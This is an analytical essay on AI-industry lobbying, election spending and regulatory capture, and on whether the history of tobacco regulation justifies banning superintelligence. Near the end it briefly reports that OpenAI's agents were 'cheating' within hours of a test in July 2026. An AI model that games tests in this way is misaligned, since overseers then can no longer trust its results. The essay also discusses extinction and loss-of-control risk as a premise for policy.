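*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways in which regulation and public bodies can come to serve companies instead of the public, a process called corporate capture. These range from lobbying and bribery to hyping a technology, sponsoring events and disregarding existing laws. The researchers looked for them in 100 news stories and counted 249 instances.

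Researchers drew 25 of the stories at random from a collection that experts had put together while discussing capture. The other 75 were Reuters articles published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. To choose these, the researchers used words in the titles to narrow about 25,000 search results to 683 Reuters articles, picked out 181 by hand and sampled from those.

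Two people read each story separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 stories, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any instance they could not agree on. This is a legitimate method, but with so little initial agreement, the total depends heavily on judgement, and two other readers might have reached a quite different one.

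The choice of stories also made a large difference to the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' stories but only 3% of those from Reuters. Overall, the experts' stories averaged 3.2 instances of capture each, compared with 2.3 for Reuters. Birhane and colleagues found none in 11 of the Reuters articles.

A sample like this can show which kinds of influence reporters describe, but not how common each kind is, because journalists write more about disputes and scandals than about quiet compliance, and private lobbying may never reach the news. Birhane and colleagues do not claim that any tactic changed a law. Their categories are also broad enough to count breaking copyright or privacy law as capture, although this is a different offence from deceiving a regulator.

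The University of Edinburgh announced in *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* that AI companies use techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The study took some of its 27 categories from earlier research on those industries, so it was bound to find some overlap. Car manufacturers and farmers also complain about red tape, so the researchers would need to code stories about other industries in the same way to show that AI companies behave like tobacco companies in particular.

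### Lobbying and election money

Political spending is the best-documented part of the accusation, because American law requires political committees to report much of it. The largest pro-industry group is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* reports that the group started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The group was modeled on Fairshake, a network the cryptocurrency industry had used to reward friendly politicians and attack hostile ones.

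Leading the Future says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Tech Brew's *Fortune favors the lobbyists* lists the main donors as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave $25 million, and the two founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each.

The network wants one set of national rules to replace differing state laws. Tech Brew reports that OpenAI asked in 2025 for national rules that would rely heavily on voluntary reporting and override stricter state laws. The tobacco industry also used weaker national or state laws to block stricter local ones. The strictness of a national law matters most, because having one can be a sensible way to avoid fifty different sets of rules.

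The other side has just as much money. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, citing CNBC's analysis of official filings, gives these totals up to 20 October 2026:

| Groups | Primaries | General election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | About $26 million | About $8 million |
| Groups that want stronger safeguards | $32.1 million | $6.9 million |

Anthropic paid for part of the spending in the second row. The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where one of the candidates, Alex Bores, had written a state law on AI safety. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against him, and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost with 35% of the vote to the winner's 39%.

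The cigarette companies agreed on a common strategy in 1953, and none of them paid to elect politicians who wanted stricter rules on smoking. Anthropic may still be donating for selfish reasons, since regulation can hurt smaller competitors more than an established company. But legislators can hear a leading AI company argue for stronger rules, which no leading cigarette maker did in the 1950s.

Some of the spending is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Intercept, which found that the network had moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke the disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

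AI super PACs bought less influence than their donors had hoped. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that they changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. Only 5% of their direct spending went to closely contested races in the general election. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) found that most of the Republicans they backed lost. In South Carolina, two pro-industry committees spent a combined $4.8 million backing Senator Darline Graham, who lost (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*).

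Like AI companies, banks, hospitals and trade unions lobby heavily. Tobacco companies became notorious for lying to the legislators they lobbied, rather than for the lobbying itself. Transformer says that Andreessen Horowitz's 2024 campaign against SB 1047 was full of false and misleading claims. This allegation is better evidence for the tobacco comparison than any of the sums in the table.

### Punishing critics

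OpenAI has the worst record here. In May 2024 Vox revealed that the company had made departing employees promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and the company dropped the condition. The agreements could have been very effective at hiding safety concerns from the public, because they put the most pressure on the people who knew OpenAI's models best.

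In 2025 OpenAI sent legal demands for documents to several non-profits that had criticised it, as part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk. One of them was Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53, the Californian transparency law. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had asked for his private messages about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was behind its critics. Even if that was the reason, a small non-profit that receives such a demand may hesitate to criticise the company again.

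The researcher Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said the company had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

The campaign against Bores also looks like punishment. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project thinks the network wanted to "intimidate" legislators out of supporting AI safety laws, as quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

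Tobacco companies went further than AI companies have in some cases. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds worked with politicians to cut off government funding for Stanton Glantz, the professor who had received the leaked Brown & Williamson papers. AI companies also tolerate some criticism that tobacco companies would not have. For example, Evan Hubinger was leading alignment work at Anthropic when he publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone.

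### Have the warnings softened?

If AI executives are behaving like tobacco executives, we would expect them to say less about the danger when they have more to lose. Altman's statements fit this pattern for a while. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models. Two years later, when OpenAI was worth far more, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". But in November 2026 he and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people.

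Amodei's warnings have become stronger as his company has grown. When he spoke to 60 Minutes, investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, and he was predicting that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Ten months later he was calling for the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic's commitments, however, had become weaker. In February 2026 it withdrew its promise to pause. Someone who read only his speeches would miss this, just as someone who read only the Frank Statement would have missed what the cigarette companies did next.

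Brockman's case is harder to interpret. He helped fund a network that attacks supporters of state AI laws, then backed out of giving it another $25 million in September 2026, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Daily Caller News Foundation. He may have changed his mind about regulation, or may always have wanted national limits and disliked only state ones.

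## Does the tobacco comparison support a ban?

AI companies share some of the tobacco industry's habits, though the leading ones do not deny the danger that campaigners fear most. Even if they had behaved exactly as tobacco companies did, that alone would not show that governments should ban superintelligence. The case for a ban depends on how dangerous the product is, and the comparison is mainly about the conduct of the people selling it.

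### What an analogy can prove

An argument from analogy is strong when the two cases share the features that produced the outcome. Even a long list of other resemblances adds very little. If a used car breaks down because of a faulty gearbox, a buyer should worry about another car with the same fault, but learns nothing about a car that is only the same colour.

People who compare AI with tobacco draw at least three conclusions, and each depends on different facts about tobacco.

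| Conclusion | What happened with tobacco, and why | Does AI share the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust company assurances | Companies misled the public because they profited from sales and knew more than outsiders | Largely |
| Regulate early | Delay cost millions of lives because the harm took decades to appear | Partly; the feared harm might come without warning |
| Ban the product worldwide | Governments restricted cigarettes but never agreed to ban them | There is no such outcome to copy |

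The comparison supports the first conclusion well. Like the tobacco companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google profit from their products and know more about them than anyone else does. That is reason enough to want an independent check on what they say, even if their executives aren't wicked.

### Why distrust is not enough

A company's bad conduct makes its safety claims weak evidence, but it does not make its product deadly. Suppose people think a new product has a 10% chance of being deadly. An honest manufacturer would call it safe 95% of the time if it was safe, and 10% of the time, by mistake, if it was deadly. Its assurance should lower people's estimate of the danger to about 1%. An assurance from a manufacturer that calls everything safe gives them no information, so their estimate should stay at 10%. If people learn that a company they trusted calls everything safe, they should go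 back from 1% to 10%, but they would need evidence about the product itself to go higher.

With cigarettes, the evidence of harm came from hospital patients. Doll and Hill published their study of these patients three years before the tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel. Smoking would have been just as deadly if every executive had been honest.

A company's silence can count against its product, because companies have more reason to hide bad results than good ones. S. J. Green, a head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run its campaign of delay and later broke with the company. Casper and colleagues quote his view that a demand for scientific proof is "usually the first reaction of the guilty". But saccharin manufacturers also asked for better evidence, and they turned out to be right. The tobacco companies' files were damning because of the findings in them, and no comparable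 files have emerged from an AI company.

The case for a ban can be made without the tobacco comparison. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues from loss of control and a comparison with nuclear weapons, and never mentions cigarettes. Part of his evidence is that AI executives warn of extinction. A campaigner who also uses the tobacco comparison to tell legislators to ignore the companies' reassurances needs to explain why they should believe these warnings.

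The usual reason for believing a damaging admission is that people seldom make one unless it is true. That applies to AI executives only if their warnings harm them, and many critics think the warnings benefit them.

### Fear as a strategy

AlgorithmWatch argues that AI companies warn about extinction to escape regulation. In early 2023 politicians worried about discrimination, deepfakes and false information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. Talk of extinction made those problems seem small and implied that only the people who had built such powerful systems could manage them. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech and then praised voluntary American rules. A few months later, according to AlgorithmWatch, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

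AlgorithmWatch thinks Elon Musk used this trick in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to derail a planned high-speed railway in California. It does not insist that AI executives conspired, and thinks it more likely that they noticed the message worked.

The order of events fits this account, but the final AI Act does not fit it well. If the companies were warning about extinction to avoid regulation, they did not succeed. The law kept its rules on AI in areas such as hiring and credit, and legislators added new duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

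*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings about AI as a threat to humanity distract the public from its present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five news items about this threat, others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, false information or lost jobs, which people still thought more likely than extinction.

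In the second experiment, however, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The larger third experiment did not find this effect. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes that Hoes described the fear of extinction as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, so she is unlikely to have biased them in its favour.

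The experiments are good evidence about newspaper readers. But AlgorithmWatch's complaint is mostly about legislators, who have time for only a few bills a year, and nobody has run a similar test on them.

### Fear as a way to limit competition

Other critics suspect a commercial motive. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, points out that customers can easily switch chatbots, so every company has to keep paying for a better model or lose customers. The companies would all save money by agreeing to compete less, but competition law forbids this, and Chinese developers, which he estimates are only four months behind, would catch up. Doctorow suspects that fear of superintelligence could persuade the American government to permit such an agreement and protect the companies from China. Amodei does propose something like this, since his plan combines coordination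 between rival companies with tighter export controls.

The American Conservative's *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* reverses the tobacco comparison by arguing that an AI company is behaving like a tobacco company when it asks for regulation. Philip Morris, which had about half of the American cigarette market, lobbied for the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. The law, which critics called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", banned free samples and branded merchandise, which a new brand might have used to win customers.

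Philip Morris had a selfish reason to want cigarettes regulated, but cigarettes were still just as deadly. An interested party can give a true warning, and a dishonest company can sell a harmless sweetener. We can use motives to judge how far to trust a speaker, but we need other evidence to judge the danger.

The suspicion also applies more to some policies than to others. A licence that only the largest companies can afford would protect them from competitors, while a ban on superintelligence would prohibit what they are spending their money to build. Sam Altman, whom Miotti quotes, says OpenAI is above all "a superintelligence research company". Someone who fears that AI companies will write their own rules therefore has more reason to object to Amodei's proposals than to Alex Sobel's bill.

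### Are the warnings sincere?

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) considers all these accounts of the companies' motives clearly false. He first cites concern about AI among people who have no company to promote. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Most of them were academics.

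His second argument is that AI executives were worried before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei took part in a long debate about the danger in October 2013, when he was not working in technology. Altman's early remarks were more flippant. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* reports that he told a conference in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

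Some insiders have also risked money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it. If talk of extinction were good for business, more of the richest technology executives would presumably talk about it. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has probably gained more from AI than any other, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology.

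Alexander's evidence makes it very unlikely that the panic was invented, but it has gaps. Worried researchers may be more willing to answer a survey about AI risk, and many academics have financial ties to AI companies. People who were sincere early on may also have other motives now. Amodei could fully believe his warnings and still choose the timing and the remedy that suit Anthropic.

Newport argues in *Dear AI Companies* that AI companies are in the wrong whether or not their warnings are sincere. He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about this as long as less careful car makers existed. He says that if AI companies believe their own warnings, they should stop immediately and try to stop everyone else, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He calls this "doom trolling"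 and wants them to behave like ordinary companies that explain what their products are for.

A reader commented on Newport's essay that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew about a grave danger and continued for profit. Those companies hid the danger, while AI companies advertise it, but the example shows that an executive can believe a warning and still not act on it, as the argument about competition also implies.

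Legislators could disregard everything that current employees of AI companies say, and so avoid having to decide what Amodei or Altman really thinks. They would lose some striking quotations, including Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, but they would still have Bengio's warnings, the survey and the independent investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, along with the objections to that evidence, including Newport's.

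### Harm that nobody has measured

The case against cigarettes rested on counting the sick and the dead. Doll and Hill, for example, questioned people who already had lung cancer. Nobody can collect similar evidence about superintelligence, because it does not exist, and this is a serious difference between the two cases.

Governments sometimes have to act before there are victims to count. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observes that we can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode. Casper and colleagues add the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. Engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of that record. Similarly, a company that has released nine harmless models has not shown that its tenth is safe, especially if the tenth is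 much more capable.

The nuclear example is of limited help because physicists could predict an explosion from reactions they had measured, while no equivalent theory predicts what a superintelligence would do. The Challenger example is a reason not to be complacent, but most machines that have worked nine times also work the tenth time.

Casper and colleagues offer a way to act despite this uncertainty. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence.

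They list 15 such measures, including a register of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. If the danger turns out to be small, the measures will have caused companies some unnecessary paperwork. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and Britain had adopted one.

For decades, cigarette companies treated uncertainty as a reason for governments to do nothing. Governments could have demanded to see the companies' own research, and this is the strongest argument for early regulation in the tobacco history. It supports requiring AI companies to disclose their research, but it doesn't support a ban on superintelligence, which would restrict what they can build. To justify a ban, supporters have to show that waiting for better evidence would be too dangerous.

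### Harm that is sudden and universal

Smoking kills slowly, so governments had time to correct their mistakes, and tobacco control saved millions of lives even though it began late. If Soares is right that the first failure of a superintelligence would be final, there would be no chance for a later correction like the 1998 settlement or Judge Kessler's ruling. Industry denial and delay would then do far more damage with AI than they did with tobacco.

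People can also largely protect themselves from the harms of smoking by not smoking, but Bommasani and colleagues note that nobody can meaningfully "opt out" of AI's effects on society once it is in wide use. The closest parallel is second-hand smoke. Many people who thought adults should be free to smoke still accepted smoke-free workplaces, because the smoke harmed colleagues who had not chosen to smoke. Everyone would be in the position of those colleagues if somebody built a superintelligence that nobody could control.

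If the danger is real, both differences strengthen the case for acting early, but they are ways in which superintelligence would be unlike cigarettes. The tobacco companies' long delay shows what an industry can do when harm is slow. It isn't evidence that superintelligence would cause harm quickly, so the history of smoking gives someone who doubts Soares's argument no reason to accept it.

That history also shows that weak early regulation can block stronger measures. From 1966, American cigarette packets had to carry a single line saying that smoking might be hazardous. Companies had lobbied for this mild wording and resisted stronger proposals, including one in South Dakota for a skull and crossbones. The federal rules then overrode the states' stricter efforts. In 1992 the Supreme Court decided that federal labelling law also blocked many smokers from suing the companies for inadequate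 warnings.

The Times Leader's reprinted editorial *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI* predicts that regulation will give AI companies similar protection when their agents do damage. An early national AI law that required little and overrode stricter state laws could repeat the mistake of 1966 and make later action harder.

### The lesson California drew

The California report uses the same tobacco history to reach a more modest conclusion. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. Three academics and policy experts, including Li Fei-Fei of Stanford, led the work. The report takes no position on any particular bill.

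Bommasani and colleagues compare the two industries because the companies that build the most advanced AI models, like tobacco companies, know more about the risks of their products than the public or the government does. They say explicitly that they do not assume the two industries have the same motives. Tobacco companies could exploit this knowledge because no law made them share it. The report therefore recommends that developers publish more about their safety practices and testing, and that governments protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators and set up a system for reporting incidents.

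AI companies did not share a good deal of information in 2024. On an index of openness for that year, major developers scored an average of 31% for information about how they reduced risks and 15% for information about their models' effects after release.

Bommasani and colleagues also use tobacco to explain why disclosure is not enough. Much of the evidence against smoking was public from 1950, but companies still confused people about it, so outsiders have to be able to check what a company publishes. Three months after the report appeared, California enacted SB 53, which made some of this disclosure compulsory but did not require outside audits.

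This is a sound use of the analogy because AI companies, like tobacco companies, have private knowledge and a financial reason to keep quiet about it. This argument does not depend on any estimate of the chance of extinction, so both Miotti and someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can accept it.

The same lesson applies to the California report. Casper and colleagues had named Li and Percy Liang, one of the report's senior advisers, among the five contributors to a 2024 article who had not disclosed their ties to AI companies. The report lists both under Stanford. These ties are a reason to check the report's reasoning instead of relying on Li's and Liang's reputations, but not a reason to assume it is wrong. The report's recommendations would put new duties on the industry.

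Transparency helps only if somebody can act on the information in time. American smoking rates fell over the half century following the Surgeon General's report, whereas OpenAI's agents were cheating within hours of starting their test in July 2026. Bommasani and colleagues accept that inaction would be extremely harmful if the people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, but say they are uncertain whether those people are right. Their report doesn't support a ban or give a reason to reject one.

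### Benefits, armies and addicted customers

A government that restricts smoking loses some tax revenue, and smokers lose something they enjoy, but the country doesn't fall behind its military rivals. AI already helps scientists and armies, so a government considering a ban on superintelligence would meet resistance from its own ministries as well as from companies. Campaigners who rely on the tobacco comparison are more likely to see the industry as the only obstacle, when rivalry between the United States and China might be a larger one.

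Miotti replies that a ban would not apply to other AI, which he regards as vital for defence, science and the economy. This is a good answer to the concern about lost benefits if weaker or more specialised AI can provide most of them. He also argues, much as Browne does, that no country gains militarily from a technology nobody can control, but the comparison with cigarettes does not help establish whether anyone could control superintelligence.

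If legislators followed the tobacco precedent closely, they would leave the product on sale with taxes, warnings and limits on where people could use it. They would also limit the industry's influence on policy, as Article 5.3 of the tobacco convention requires, and refuse voluntary agreements like the White House accord. These measures could make companies more careful with existing models, but none of them would stop anyone from building superintelligence.

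Supporters of a ban can reply that governments never went further with tobacco because so many people were already addicted. Superintelligence has no users yet, so banning it now would take away only the expectation of future benefits. By this reasoning, the time to ban cigarettes would have been before the 1880s, when machines made them cheap enough for mass consumption.

This is a strong reply, and it makes the failure of tobacco bans less relevant, but it does not make enforcement easy. A tobacco ban could still save many lives even if smugglers sometimes evaded it, whereas one successful superintelligence project could be enough to defeat a ban.

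### Better precedents for a ban

Leaded petrol and CFCs are more promising comparisons, because the world has almost entirely stopped using both. Leaded petrol is the weaker of the two, because each country benefited directly from ending its own use, while a country that gave up superintelligence alone would remain exposed to any built elsewhere. Governments ended the use of leaded petrol in road vehicles one country at a time, over about fifty years. When the United States removed lead from its petrol, American children had less lead in their blood regardless of what other countries did.

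CFCs are a much closer comparison to superintelligence than tobacco is. Ozone loss threatened people in every country, including those that used no CFCs. The United States also restricted CFCs in aerosols based on Molina and Rowland's prediction, years before scientists reported the ozone loss over Antarctica. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who note that the prediction led scientists to look for the damage.

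Governments banned CFCs under the Montreal Protocol because the chemicals damaged the ozone layer. That reason did not depend on exposing anyone's secrets, and it would have applied even if DuPont had behaved perfectly. For supporters of a worldwide ban on superintelligence, the treaty is therefore a more useful precedent than forty years of tobacco litigation.

Ozone depletion still differs from superintelligence in important ways. Chemists could test in a laboratory how chlorine destroys ozone, and measurements later confirmed that the ozone layer was thinning. The Montreal Protocol could also survive some cheating, as it did after the illegal emissions from eastern China.

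The other main difference is that superintelligence has no agreed substitute. A refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant, so the public gave up very little and DuPont could sell the replacement. Whether there is a substitute for superintelligence depends on what people want it for. Someone who wants new medicines may be satisfied with specialised AI, which today's companies could build and sell, but a government that wants a decisive advantage over its rivals has no safe alternative, because anything that gave it the same power would frighten those rivals just as much.

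Substitutes do not always have to exist before a ban. A firm limit gave DuPont a reason to resume its search for new chemicals. A ban on superintelligence might similarly move money and researchers into specialised medical AI. But it would not create a substitute for military dominance, so governments that want superintelligence for that purpose would need a different reason to give it up, such as proof that their rivals had done so.
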